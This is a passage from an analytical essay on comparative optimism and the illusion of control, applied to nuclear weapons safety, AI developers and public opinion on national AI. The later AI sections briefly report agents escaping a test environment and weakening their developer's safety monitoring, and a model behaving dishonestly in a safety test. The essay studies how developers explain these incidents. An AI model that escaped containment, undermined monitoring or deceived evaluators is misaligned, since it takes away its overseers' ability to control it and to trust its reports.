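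Records of who wins wars don't settle whether governments have these biases either. Johnson, Weidmann and Cederman (2011), in *Fortune Favours the Bold*, cite estimates that states that started wars have lost a quarter to a half of them since 1500, and most of them since 1945. The longer record is compatible with perfect judgement, because a government that attacks only when it has a 65% chance of winning should still lose about 35% of the wars it starts. The record since 1945 is harder to explain without optimism, though some governments may have knowingly accepted poor odds.

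### Players, groups and officials

In 2006, Dominic Johnson, Rose McDermott and five colleagues used a wargame to test the link between optimism and aggression. About 200 people from around Cambridge, Massachusetts, not all of them students, each ran an imaginary country. In each of six rounds, they could negotiate, threaten, fight, surrender or do nothing, and they divided their country's wealth between the military, infrastructure and cash. Before the game, they predicted their rank among the players, from 1 (best) to 200 (worst).

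Accurate predictions of the players' own ranks would have averaged about 100. Players who avoided war predicted an average rank of 75, and those who went on to attack without provocation predicted 60. Both groups were too optimistic, the attackers more so. Those who expected to do best tended to do worst. The link between overconfidence and unprovoked attacks was statistically significant only among men, according to Kahneman and Renshon.

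This is better evidence of optimism than most questionnaires provide. Ranks are spread evenly, so an unlucky minority cannot distort the average as it does on Weinstein's scale, and players who had no idea how good they were should have guessed a middle rank. The evidence that optimism causes attacks is weaker, because a competitive temperament could produce both. The players also made their decisions alone, which foreign ministers rarely do.

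Joshua Kertzer and three colleagues examined group decisions in *Hawkish Biases and Group Decision Making*, which the journal International Organization published in 2022. In three large experiments, they compared people deciding alone with groups of equals and groups that had a leader. They tested three biases:

- Reactive devaluation is thinking less of a proposal because an adversary made it. In an earlier experiment by other researchers, Israeli Jews rated a real Israeli peace plan lower when they were told that it came from the Palestinians.
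- The intentionality bias is the tendency to assume that someone who causes harm meant to.
- Risk-seeking in losses is gambling to avoid a certain loss. Most people would rather take a 90% chance of losing $1,000 than lose $900 for sure, although the average loss is the same.

Neither diverse nor homogeneous groups were significantly less biased than individuals, and the two kinds did about equally well. This suggests that discussion alone isn't enough to remove a bias. Committees may well also show the double standard that Oskamp found in American students, since it is close to reactive devaluation. But the experiments didn't test the illusion of control or comparative optimism, and the groups lacked much of what might help a government, such as an intelligence service, a written procedure and a record of its past mistakes.

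Experienced officials seem to judge probabilities no better than other people when they answer quickly. For *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, Friedman (2025) collected 63,130 estimates from 1,894 military and civilian security officials from more than forty NATO members and partners. Statements they gave a 90% chance of being true were true 57% of the time, and statements they gave a 10% chance were true 32% of the time. The officials were roughly as overconfident as 775 people from outside government who took one of the same surveys.

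Overconfidence in this sense means too much certainty, not optimism. An official who is too sure that a rival's weapon will fail makes the same mistake as one who is too sure that his own will work. But Friedman also found that officials lean towards believing whatever statement they are asked about. He asked some how likely it was that Boko Haram had killed more civilians than ISIS, and others how likely it was that ISIS had killed more than Boko Haram. Across 280 questions of this kind, the average answers to the two versions added up to 110% instead of 100%.

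That result matters for measuring an own-other gap. Suppose two identical systems each have a 50% chance of an accident, and the wording adds 5 points to every answer. Officials asked how likely their own system is to be safe will say 55%, which leaves 45% for an accident. If they are asked how likely the rival's system is to have an accident, they will also say 55%. The wording has created a 10-point gap between systems that the officials may regard as equally dangerous. Using the same wording for both systems avoids this.

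The finished work of government analysts looks better than these quick answers. Friedman describes a study by David Mandel and Alan Barnes of 1,514 forecasts by Canadian intelligence analysts, who were underconfident. Another study, of 199 American intelligence judgements about the spread of nuclear weapons, found that they were quite overconfident at first but improved over time. Colleagues' reviews and years of feedback may have corrected the analysts' first impressions, or analysts may learn to hedge because a confident error can damage a career. Friedman thinks it is not obvious whether institutions reduce, preserve or amplify their members' overconfidence.

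Whether these biases survive may depend on who can contradict the leader. McDermott (2026), in *The Influence of Psychological Factors in the Search for Strategic Stability*, argues that many leaders of new nuclear powers head personal regimes in which institutions and public opinion restrain them less, which gives their own psychology more influence over what the country does. This is plausible, but institutions can also overrule a leader who is judging accurately, and they help only if the people in them make different mistakes from the leader.

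### When overconfidence pays

Johnson and his colleagues built a computer model to test whether competition punishes organisations that overestimate their strength, and found that it rewards them instead. The model has 50 states on a grid of 900 provinces. Each state multiplies its own strength by a fixed confidence factor when it decides whether to attack, but its true strength determines its chance of winning. For example, a state with 100 units of resources might have a neighbour with 120. With a factor of 1, the state sees that it is weaker and does not attack. With a factor of 1.3, it believes it has 130 units and attacks.

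One would expect the second state to lose more wars, and it does. But overconfident states came to dominate the grid at every combination of settings the researchers tried, as long as war itself cost little. In those runs, the typical surviving state overestimated its strength by about 60% on average. There were three reasons:

- Overconfident states fought more often, so some of them won several wars early and grew too strong to stop.
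- They often attacked a weak neighbour at the same moment as somebody else, which forced it to divide its defences.
- If states attack only when they expect an overwhelming advantage, an accurate state passes up wars that it would probably win, while an overconfident one fights them.

The result describes the states that survived, but many other overconfident states did not. Similarly, the richest person leaving a casino may be a reckless gambler, even though reckless gamblers usually lose. The advantage also shrank as the researchers made fighting use up more resources, and Johnson and colleagues do not claim that overconfidence still helps states today. Johnson nonetheless develops the idea in *Strategic Instincts* (2020), arguing that biases, including overconfidence, can give leaders an advantage in the right circumstances.

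The Overcoming Bias blog post *Do Biases Favor Hawks?* makes a related objection to Kahneman and Renshon. It argues that although war is bad for the world, a bias towards war might be good for the country that has it, since confidence is a credible sign of ability. A later comment under the post gives what seems to be the right answer for present purposes, which is that a bias is a failure of accuracy even if it brings success.

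The objection does change what a bias implies, because an organisation that has grown large by being overconfident has little reason to doubt itself, and its success is poor evidence that its estimates are accurate. But in the model, the advantages of overconfidence come from contests with other states. A show of confidence may persuade a rival to back down, but it does not stop a faulty switch from causing an accident.

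### Nuclear weapons and the belief in control

Nuclear weapons are the closest historical case of governments trusting their own dangerous technology. In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan used the American record to test two theories. The first is that good design, training and backup systems can make a dangerous operation extremely reliable. The second, developed by the sociologist Charles Perrow, is that serious accidents are bound to happen eventually in complicated systems that leave little time to correct a mistake. Sagan expected the first theory to do well, because no American weapon had ever exploded by accident. But he found so many near-accidents that he came to favour the second.

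Some of the safeguards themselves caused trouble. During the Cuban missile crisis in October 1962, a guard at a base in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at a figure climbing the fence, probably a bear, and set off the sabotage alarm. At Volk Field in Wisconsin, faulty wiring triggered the alarm that ordered pilots to take off. Believing that a war had begun, they ran to their nuclear-armed fighters, and an officer drove onto the runway to stop them. The safeguard made that kind of accident more likely, so its ΔP, in the terms used earlier, had the wrong sign.

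Sagan also found that organisations learned less from such events than they could have. Officials had reputations to protect, so they tended to blame individual operators or treat a narrow escape as proof that the system worked. This resembles self-serving attribution, but it can happen without anyone deceiving themselves if the people who write the reports know what their superiors want to read.

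The best-documented narrow escape came nearly two years before the Cuban crisis, on 24 January 1961, when a B-52 bomber broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and dropped two hydrogen bombs. The Air Force told the public that the bombs were unarmed and that there was no danger of a nuclear explosion. Eight years later, Parker Jones, a safety engineer at Sandia National Laboratories, reviewed the accident in a secret memo, which became public in 2013. One bomb had gone through most of the steps of a real attack and come down by parachute. Three of its four safety mechanisms had given no protection. The fourth was a "simple, dynamo-technology, low voltage switch", and Jones thought a short circuit during the break-up could have defeated that too.

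The number of safeguards can give a false impression of control. Suppose that each of four safeguards fails in one accident out of 100. If they fail independently, all four will fail in one accident out of 100 million. But several of the bomb's mechanisms were designed to respond to its release from the aircraft, and the aircraft's break-up released it. If a single event disables three safeguards at once, only the fourth can prevent an explosion, and the chance of an explosion in such an accident is one in 100.

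Senior officials did not all share the confidence of the public statement, though a study of official press releases would not have shown this. According to the minutes of a meeting in January 1963, Defense Secretary Robert McNamara told colleagues that only the slightest margin of chance had averted a nuclear explosion in North Carolina. He also thought it unlikely that the Soviet Union was spending as much as the United States to prevent accidental launches. He saw a difference between the two countries, but he gave a reason for it and did not claim that his own side was safe.

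His reason may still have been incomplete. As far as historians know, the Soviet Union didn't keep nuclear-armed bombers constantly in the air, as the United States did for much of the 1960s, so it didn't need to spend anything on making such flights safe. The United States stopped the flights in 1968, after two more bombers had crashed and scattered radioactive material in Spain and Greenland.

One can reasonably argue that the safeguards at Goldsboro worked. Engineers install several because they expect some to fail, and the remaining switch was meant to stop a bomb from exploding unless the crew had armed it. The crew had not armed it, and it did not explode. The Pentagon lists 32 serious American nuclear weapons accidents from 1950 to 1980, none of which caused a nuclear explosion.

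This record rules out the worst estimates, but it is consistent with alarming ones. If each of the 32 accidents had carried a 9% chance of a nuclear explosion, there would still have been about a 5% chance that none of them caused one. Some of the early bombs also lacked their nuclear cores at the time and could not have produced a nuclear explosion, so fewer than 32 of the accidents really tested the safeguards.

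Chatham House (2022), a British research institute, notes that human judgement has frequently averted nuclear near misses, but also that people disagree a great deal about what a near miss is and whether certain historical cases were close calls. Technical safeguards address only part of the risk, since a leader may also lose self-control. Pauly and McDermott (2023), in *The Psychology of Nuclear Brinkmanship*, list self-control alongside accidents as a source of risk when governments threaten each other with nuclear war.

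Benoît Pelopidas, a French scholar of nuclear weapons, thinks that officials and academics are too confident that nuclear crises can be managed. In *The Unbearable Lightness of Luck* (2017), he argues that even when they mention luck in discussing the Cuban missile crisis, they still draw lessons as if good management had produced the outcome. By luck, he means that disaster was avoided for reasons unrelated to anyone's control, or despite failures of control.

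It can be hard to tell whether an organisation avoided disaster through skill or luck. In September 1983, a Soviet warning system reported incoming American missiles, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged it to be a false alarm. The Soviet military could claim credit if it had chosen and trained its officers to doubt the system, but if most of his colleagues would have reported an attack, the country was lucky that Petrov was on duty. To find out, the military would have had to present the same alarm to other officers in a drill and count how many judged it false.

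## Applying the tests to AI developers

The Goldsboro memo stayed secret for decades, but a lawsuit has already revealed what AI developers thought of one another. Elon Musk co-founded OpenAI in 2015, left in 2018 and sued it in 2024, accusing its chief executive, Sam Altman, and others of betraying its non-profit mission. The trial took place in Oakland, California, in April and May 2026. Many of the founders' emails had become public earlier in the case, and *OpenAI Email Archives* collects them. In these emails, people who considered AI dangerous explain why they should build it first.

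### The fears behind OpenAI

In May 2015, Altman wrote to Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, so it would be good "for someone other than Google to do it first". Altman didn't say why he distrusted Google, but Musk gave a reason at the trial when he testified that Google's co-founder, Larry Page, had told him it would be fine for AI to wipe out humanity as long as AI survived, according to Dawn's *Musk says OpenAI owes its takeoff to his connections* (2026).

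Musk also feared DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. In February 2016, he wrote that it was causing him "extreme mental stress" because of its "one mind to rule the world philosophy". In September 2017, two other OpenAI founders, Ilya Sutskever and Greg Brockman, wrote that OpenAI's goal was to avoid an "AGI dictatorship". (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most of what people can.) They shared Musk's worry that DeepMind's head, Demis Hassabis, could create such a dictatorship.

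Hassabis was worried about OpenAI, whose founders were promising to share their technology openly. In a January 2016 email, he told Musk that this approach was "actually very dangerous" (Internal Tech Emails, *Demis Hassabis emails Elon Musk*, 2026).

These fears concern different claims:

| Who feared whom | The fear | The claim it concerns |
|---|---|---|
| Musk, of Page | Page would let AI replace humanity | The owner's intentions |
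| Musk, of DeepMind | One mind would rule the world | The owner's intentions, and what everyone else would suffer |
| Sutskever and Brockman, of Hassabis | He could become a dictator | What everyone else would suffer |
| Hassabis, of OpenAI | Sharing AI openly would add to the danger | The owner's control |

The emails express no fear that Google's AI would malfunction or escape. The founders mainly feared a dictatorship, which would require an AI that obeys, so their fear presupposed that DeepMind would control its system rather well. The emails therefore don't show the founders judging accidents to be less likely with their own AI than with Google's. Only Hassabis's objection was about control, since a developer that gives its technology away cannot decide who uses it. Sutskever partly agreed, replying that it would make sense to become less open as AI came closer.

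Other messages are too vague to classify. In February 2018, Shivon Zilis, an associate of Musk, told him there was a "very low probability of a good future" unless someone slowed Hassabis down, according to PC Gamer's *Elon Musk, Sam Altman and the world's billionaires are terrified*. She may have feared Hassabis's intentions, his carelessness or just his lead.

OpenAI's founders trusted their own motives but did not think they were better than DeepMind at building AI. On the day OpenAI launched, Musk told the team that they were "outmanned and outgunned by a ridiculous margin", but that "we have right on our side". In December 2018, after leaving, he put the chance that OpenAI would become relevant to DeepMind without dramatic changes at 0%, "Not 1%". Events can show people that they misjudged their skill, as when OpenAI became a serious rival to Google, but it is much harder for people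 to find out that they have overrated their own motives.

Altman's early plan for using the technology relied heavily on those motives. In June 2015, he proposed that a foundation own it and use it "for the good of the world". Where it wasn't obvious what that meant, five people, including himself and Musk, would decide.

Sutskever and Brockman eventually judged their own side by the standard they applied to Hassabis. In 2017, Musk wanted initial control of a new for-profit company, though he said this would change quickly. They objected that the arrangement could give him "unilateral absolute control over the AGI", whatever he intended at the time. They also admitted they had been "careless in our thinking about the implications of control for the world", and that the prospect of money had kept them from objecting sooner. Musk replied nine minutes later that he had had enough and would stop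 funding OpenAI until they firmly committed to staying.

### Musk's rival company

OpenAI says Musk left because he thought Google needed a serious competitor and wanted to build one himself. He started another AI company, xAI, in 2023. At the trial, his lawyer said that AI could kill everyone. The judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, called it "ironic" that Musk, "despite these risks, is creating a company that's in the exact space". She added that some people did not want to put "the future of humanity in Mr. Musk's hands", as The A.V. Club's *OpenAI trial judge tells Elon Musk to knock it off* reports.

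Building a technology one fears can be consistent with that fear if somebody will build it anyway and one would handle it more safely than they would. Altman's first email contained both ideas, at least in outline. But Musk, Altman and Hassabis could all reason this way, and at most one of them can be the safest developer. If Nordgren's findings about choice apply here, believing that somebody will build the technology anyway may also make one's own project look safer.

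Musk's lawsuit also invites the charge of a double standard, because he objected to OpenAI's pursuit of profit while running a for-profit AI company. When asked at the trial why xAI was not a charity, he answered that for-profit companies "can be socially beneficial". He maintained that OpenAI had promised to remain a non-profit and had accepted his money on that basis. xAI had made no such promise, so he could criticise OpenAI and still apply the same standard to both companies. But his answer about xAI undermines any argument that the profit motive alone makes OpenAI dangerous.

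The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that Musk lost the case in May and said he would appeal. The outcome doesn't show whose AI is safer, and the judge had made clear she did not want the trial to become a debate about AI's dangers. The emails are also a biased sample of what the founders thought. Lawyers for each side looked for messages that would embarrass the other, and the founders wrote some of the emails to raise money or keep employees.

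### How much control do builders think they have?

Studies of larger groups give a better idea of how people who work on AI judge their control over it. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) reports a survey of 111 AI experts, about two thirds of them academics and 16% from industry. One statement they rated was that we can always turn off our AIs if they behave badly. Of those who knew at least a fair amount about scalable oversight (methods for supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors), 15% agreed, compared with 41% of the others.

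Field suggests that some scepticism about AI's dangers comes from not knowing the research. Knowledge may well weaken an illusion of control, but people who are already worried may also be more likely to study the subject. Safety researchers made up 9% of the sample, and most of them came from a single AI safety fellowship. If all of them knew about scalable oversight and none agreed with the statement, which is roughly what their answers suggest, then about 25% of the other well-informed respondents agreed with it. Excluding the safety researchers would therefore shrink the difference between the groups from 26 percentage points to 16.

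Field also had participants read one of four randomly assigned texts, including an essay by the AI researcher Stuart Russell on the difficulty of controlling AI. Their opinions hardly changed. A short text can't replace years of study, but if ignorance were the main cause of their confidence, one might have expected a larger effect.

People in industry agreed slightly less than academics with the statement about turning AI off, averaging 2.71 against 2.93 on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). There were too few people from industry for the difference to mean much, but the result doesn't support the idea that building AI systems makes people feel more in control of them.

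For *The Perils of Agency*, Lee, He and colleagues (2026) interviewed 35 IBM developers who had built AI agents. The developers ranked risks to their own products and explained their rankings. Fourteen considered how robust their system was, and they tended to give a risk lower priority when they trusted the parts involved. One was less worried about a certain kind of error because the team's agents "don't hallucinate anymore, especially with the larger models".

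This shows that perceived control affects which risks developers work on. That may be reasonable, since an engineer with limited time should not spend it on a part that works. But ten of the developers had trouble assessing the risks of agents at all. One, who worked on a legal agent, said there was almost no way to tell correct results from incorrect ones. A team in that position can't measure a safeguard's ΔP, so it has little evidence to check its confidence against.

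Many of the developers had doubts about their own safeguards. Seventeen worried that their safeguards were inconsistent, often because the safeguards themselves ran on AI models. One called such a safeguard "another point of failure". A developer who had dealt with a risk by adding a disclaimer called the disclaimer "a crappy solution".

Fifteen of the 35 developers said some risks came from other teams' components or fell outside their own responsibilities. One called the agent "just a tool for the office worker" and suggested the worker was to blame if it did not work well. This resembles self-serving attribution, but some of the risks did come from other teams, and another developer said an employee should not lose their job over an agent's mistake. All 35 had already worked on reducing risks, so they may be more careful than most developers.

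### The risks developers leave out

Developers' written warnings show which risks they think of, or are willing to mention, when nobody is interviewing them. Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues (2025), in *The AI Model Risk Catalog*, examined about 460,000 model cards, the descriptions that developers publish with their models on Hugging Face. Only 14% had a section on risks, and about 85% of those sections contained no real information. The researchers compared the risks that developers did list with 869 incidents in a database based on news reports:

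| Type of risk | Share of risks developers listed | Share of recorded harms |
|---|---|---|
| Discrimination and toxic content | 44% | 27% |
| Failures and limitations of the system | 37% | 24% |
| Misinformation | 10% | 13% |
| Malicious use | 4% | 22% |

Self-serving attribution would predict the opposite pattern. A developer who wanted to avoid blame could write mostly about criminals misusing the model, but these developers wrote mostly about the model's own faults. They may have done so because they test their models regularly and rarely meet the fraudsters who use them, much as Kahneman and Renshon's general knows his own plan better than the enemy's.

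A less flattering explanation is that developers list faults as a disclaimer. If a model card warns against relying on the model for medical decisions, its developer can blame a doctor who does so anyway. The percentages also measure how often developers write about misuse, not how likely they think it is. News reports are biased toward misuse, since a deepfake scam makes a better story than a model that fails on long texts.

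Large companies also acknowledge some AI risks and not others. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Unmitigated?*, searched public documents from 200 of the world's largest companies for 24 kinds of AI risk. The 100 largest included 13 developers of general-purpose AI. Eleven of these (85%) acknowledged the risk of discrimination, but only two (15%) acknowledged misalignment, which here means AI acting against the goals or values of people such as its designers and users. None of the 100 companies acknowledged the risk that competitors would race to release AI at the expense of safety, although experts had rated it one of the most severe.

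The study covers only publicly traded companies, so it leaves out OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek. It also can't distinguish a company that doesn't recognise a risk from one that keeps quiet about it. A company may find it easier to admit that its AI could discriminate, a problem that regulators already know well, than that the AI could work against its makers.

None of these four studies asked developers to rate their own company and a rival on the same scale, so they do not measure an own-other gap. They are about how much control builders believe they have and which dangers they notice. Hints about how developers compare themselves with rivals have to come from their public statements.

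### The warnings of 2026

In 2026, several people at the leading companies said that nobody had AI sufficiently under control. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that "no lab has solved alignment and monitoring to a sufficient degree" to keep scaling up responsibly at full speed for much longer, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*. Jacob Coxon, who announced that he was leaving Anthropic, wrote that neither it nor OpenAI was "acting responsibly."

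Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, supported Coxon's warning. He put the chance that AI will kill all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. He believed Anthropic was "trying its best", but said it had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence, AI far more capable than people.

More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, also signed a petition called "Pacing the Frontier", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. They urged the American government to support an international system that could slow AI development, and said that no lab could slow down alone because of "intense competitive pressure".

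Such statements are hard to reconcile with strong absolute optimism, but people who lose that optimism can still be comparatively optimistic. Suppose a researcher used to put the chance of a serious accident at 5% for her own lab and 15% for its rivals, and now puts it at 20% and 30%. She has become much more worried, but she still rates her own lab's risk 10 percentage points lower than its rivals'.

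Absolute optimism may not have fallen. OpenAI's founders were already frightened of AI in 2015, when Altman was wondering whether anyone could stop it. But developers now seem to be afraid of something different. The founders wrote mainly about what other people might do with AI, while Pachocki and Hubinger wrote about whether companies like their own could control it. Because these are different people answering different questions, their statements can't show how much anyone's estimate of the risk has changed.

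Altman's views can be followed over the whole period. In 2015, he was ready to let five people decide how to use the technology for the good of the world. In 2026, after OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment, he said this was the first security breach he had felt "viscerally", and that the industry might have to slow down to give society time to adapt. This suggests he has become less confident, but he has given no pair of estimates that would confirm it.

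The evidence on comparative optimism is even thinner. Pachocki's statement covers all labs, so it doesn't rate OpenAI above its rivals, but he could still believe that OpenAI is safer. If being safe enough required a score of 90, he could give OpenAI 60 and its rivals 30. Coxon criticised his own employer as well as its main competitor. Hubinger praised Anthropic's effort but didn't say that OpenAI was trying less hard, and effort concerns intentions rather than control.

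Altman and Musk spoke much better of themselves at the trial. Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* reports that Musk presented himself as the defender of OpenAI's original safety mission. Altman testified that Musk had wanted to control OpenAI, and described himself as "an honest and trustworthy businessperson". Witnesses in a lawsuit have good reason to praise themselves, but these statements match the founding emails, in which comparative optimism was about character rather than skill.

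### Why staff might rate their own lab as safer

If a survey found that staff rated their own lab as safer than its rivals, this would not prove that working there had biased them, because they might have chosen the lab for that reason. Suppose 100 researchers are choosing between two labs. Fifty think the chance of a serious accident is 10% at the first lab and 20% at the second, and the other fifty think the reverse. If they all join the lab they consider safer, the staff of each lab will rate its risk 10 percentage points lower than the other's, just as they did before they joined.

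The people who chose boxes in Klusowski's experiments looked optimistic for the same reason. Resignations like Coxon's would strengthen the effect, because when people who have lost faith in a lab leave, their low ratings no longer count among its staff's. A researcher could separate the two explanations by asking job candidates to rate several labs before they accept an offer and again a year later. If the gap between a lab's rating and the others' grew among candidates who joined it, but not among similar candidates who went elsewhere, that would suggest the job had affected their judgement.

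Public warnings may not reflect what people believe either. Alex Bores, a New York state legislator, wrote that technology companies have a long history of saying one thing and paying lobbyists to do the opposite, citing OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory outside audits. According to Altman, OpenAI also helped write the petition, so it was not purely a protest by employees. Actions that require a sacrifice are better evidence, such as Coxon giving up his job or OpenAI pausing some of its model development after its agents escaped.

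The petition provides some evidence against a double standard. Its signatories attributed their own companies' racing to circumstances, as the actor-observer asymmetry predicts, but they gave rival labs the same excuse, and competitive pressure may really explain the racing. The petition also shows that a company's official silence is a poor guide to its employees' views. Some employees of Google's parent company and Meta signed, although both companies were among the 100 whose documents did not acknowledge such a race.

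### "A severe form of dishonesty"

Developers' explanations of their own accidents test more directly whether they excuse themselves. The UK AI Security Institute tested Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 in July 2026. In an assessment published that October, Anthropic called the model's conduct in the test "a severe form of dishonesty". The same month, OpenAI described two cases in which its agents had weakened its safety monitoring. OpenAI said this could be "benign" over-persistence, but that it had no satisfying explanation.

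Anthropic used a harsh word, "dishonesty", for its own product's behaviour, which self-serving attribution would not predict. The company could have blamed circumstances, since the test ran with the model's cybersecurity safeguards switched off. Under the rules for blind coding, a fault in the model counts as internal to its developer. However, "dishonesty" describes what the model did without explaining why. The explanation has to include how Anthropic trained and tested the model, and a developer can condemn a model's behaviour while saying little about its own decisions.

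"Benign" over-persistence is a kinder description because it makes the fault sound like an excess of a good quality. But OpenAI offered this explanation only as a possibility and admitted that it was unsatisfying. A company determined to excuse itself would probably have adopted the explanation without reservation.

The two phrases don't show that Anthropic judges itself more strictly than OpenAI judges itself. Anthropic's model had acted against people outside the company, while the agents in OpenAI's two cases had interfered with OpenAI's own monitoring, so a difference in tone may be justified. The blind test for accident reports could check for a double standard, but only if each company also gave an account of the other's incidents.

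## Applying the tests to governments and publics judging national AI

Most of the evidence on how people compare their own country's AI with other countries' comes from opinion polls. People in many countries favor their own country, but pollsters have mostly asked about regulation and products, and rarely about accidents or loss of control.

### Trust in one's own country

In early 2025, Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, asked people in 25 countries whom they trusted to regulate AI effectively. The sample included 28,333 adults outside the United States. Poushter, Fagan and Corichi's *Trust in own country to regulate use of AI* (2025) reports that the median share with at least some trust in their own country was 55%. Pew's *Trust in the EU, U.S. and China to regulate use of AI* reports medians of 53% for the European Union, 37% for the United States and 27% for China.

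Pew's question is about rules, so the 28-point gap between 55% and 27% doesn't measure the difference in risk people see between their own side's AI and others'. Someone may trust the EU because it passes strict privacy laws, although few of the most capable AI systems are European, so the EU has few to lose control of. Someone else may trust Washington to write good rules and still think an American system is the most likely to escape human control.

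The answers from a single country are more informative than the medians. Among Americans, 44% trusted the United States to regulate AI, 43% trusted the EU and 13% trusted China. Their distrust is specific to China, since simply favouring their own side would have lowered the EU's figure too. It may have a lot to do with their general opinion of China. In all 25 countries, people with a favourable opinion of China were more likely to trust it on AI. In Turkey, 55% of those who liked China trusted it to regulate AI, against 21% of those who didn't. The gap in Turkey was even wider for the United States, at 57% against 12%, and few of these people can have studied either country's AI rules.

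Parallel surveys in the United States and China come closer to testing both sides of the rivalry. Li (2025), in *Public Trust in Global AI Governance Across Geopolitical Rivals*, found that people in each country trusted their own government most on AI governance and the rival government least. Unlike the five developers in the example, who couldn't all be right, both publics could be right if they took "trust" to mean trust to look after people like them, since each government has more reason to protect its own people than the other country's. To show that one of the publics must be wrong, a survey would need a question with the same correct answer for everybody, such as how likely each country's developers are to lose control of a system within a year.

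### Publics that distrust their own government

People do not always trust their own country most to regulate AI. In India, 89% of adults trusted their country to do so, but in Greece only 22% did. Around four in ten Greeks trusted the EU to regulate AI, nearly twice the share who trusted their own country.

In Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026*, a February 2026 survey of 5,119 adults, 67% of Americans had little or no confidence in the government's ability to regulate AI effectively, and 59% had little or no confidence that American companies could develop it responsibly, The Next Web reported. Only 47% of Americans had expressed distrust in the 25-country survey a year earlier, but Pew worded that question differently. When Pew asked about confidence in 2024, 62% had little or none, so the real change is probably small. In Stanford HAI's *Public Opinion*, another international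 comparison, 31% of Americans trusted their own government to regulate AI responsibly, the lowest share of any public surveyed. The average was 54%, and in Singapore it was 81%.

For many Americans, "our side" seems to mean their party more than their country. Pew Research Center found that in 2024, when Joe Biden was president, 70% of Republicans and 54% of Democrats lacked confidence in the government to regulate AI. By February 2026, with Donald Trump in office, Democrats had become the more sceptical party, according to Pew's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP*. Poushter and colleagues also found that in most of the countries Pew surveyed, supporters of the governing party were more likely to trust their country on AI. People may overrate a government because they voted for it, but they may also correctly expect it to write rules they like.

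Other polls from the autumn of 2026 show little complacency. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll, most American voters thought that the Trump administration and Congress were not taking AI's risks seriously enough (Political Wire, *Most Say Trump, Congress Don't Take AI Risks Seriously*, 2026). Eight in ten adults wanted the government to prioritize keeping AI under human control (Labow, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, 2026). Americans trusted independent experts more than the government or the AI industry to regulate the technology (Navigator Research, *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

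Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) comes closest to measuring concern about loss of control. It found that 73% of Americans were concerned about AI as a potential threat to human survival, though they worried much more about people using AI to harm others. The poll did not have separate questions for American and Chinese AI. Pollsters could measure an own-other gap by asking each person the survival question twice, once about each country's systems, in the same words and in random order.

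### Trust in a country's products

Public First, a London consultancy, asked more than 18,000 people in 15 countries about AI models rather than regulators. The Next Web's *The world thinks China is winning the AI race* reports that people trusted models from their own country most, followed by Japanese models, with American ones just behind. Chinese models drew both strong trust and strong distrust. Public First did not run the poll in China, according to the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *China's AI models lead the global race but lack in trust*, so the results can't show whether Chinese people also favour their own models.

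Trust in a model can mean many things. More than three quarters of respondents thought it important to keep their data inside their own country, so some may have been thinking mainly about who would read their messages. The countries included Nigeria and Indonesia, which have hardly any internationally known models of their own, so people there may have been rating an idea more than a product they had used. The distrust also seems fairly mild. Of the non-Americans, 19% said they did not trust an American model, but most people who distrusted American models were using ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini anyway.

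People who trust their own country more do not necessarily think it is better at building AI. In 11 of the 15 countries, China ranked above the United States on perceived capability. Americans seem to agree. Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) reports that in June 2026, 36% thought China was more advanced in developing AI, 12% thought the United States was, and a third were not sure. Americans who wanted to flatter their own country would have answered differently. If more capable systems are harder to control, as the UN's expert panel suggests they can be, Americans who think China is ahead could have a consistent reason to worry more about Chinese AI, though they might be wrong about who is ahead.

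### Changing only the label

Experimenters can test whether a system's country of origin affects how people judge it by giving everyone the same system and changing only the country they name as its source. Polls about real American and Chinese systems can't isolate this effect, because the systems also differ in quality. In similar Cold War studies, students judged the same act by two countries.

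*The persuasive power of large language models* (Liu, Hinrichs and Kunst, 2026) reports an experiment with 403 American adults, run in April 2026. Half read about "DiscoveryAI", a new model from an American company, and half read an otherwise identical description of "ZhengheAI", from a Chinese company. Participants rated how much they trusted the model, then debated it for three rounds about either government surveillance or whether social media makes people stupid. They were all actually debating GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, which argued against the view they had stated.

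The label had no detectable effect on trust in the model's competence. But people who were told the model was Chinese scored 0.26 standard deviations lower on what the researchers call human-like trust, which covers whether the model has integrity and cares about its users. If scores are normally distributed, a randomly chosen reader of the American description would score higher on this measure than a randomly chosen reader of the Chinese one about 57% of the time.

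Despite this difference, the model moved people's opinions about 10 points towards its position on a scale from 0 to 100. The label had no clear effect on the size of this shift or on how objective people thought the model had been.

National self-regard doesn't seem to explain the lower trust. Participants who scored high on collective narcissism, an inflated and defensive belief in the greatness of one's own nation, were not especially suspicious of the Chinese model. Perhaps the distrust comes from what Americans in general have heard about China.

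The first of three studies in the political scientist Edmund Cheng's *One Schema, Two Verdicts?* (2026) analysed social media discussions of domestic and foreign technology. Cheng does not name the country, but the examples fit China: a hardware company under foreign sanctions, a celebrated home-grown AI agent and a well-known foreign one. Stories about the nation as a victim, which began with the sanctions, reappeared when people discussed the foreign AI, while they described the domestic AI in terms of breakthroughs and pride.

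Social media users choose what to write about, so Cheng also ran an experiment, registering the plan before collecting the data. Messages about a technological threat to the nation significantly lowered people's positive feelings towards the foreign AI system, even though the system had not changed. But a message about a hostile foreign power may give people relevant information about that power's intentions, and feeling less warmly towards a product is not the same as thinking its makers will lose control of it.

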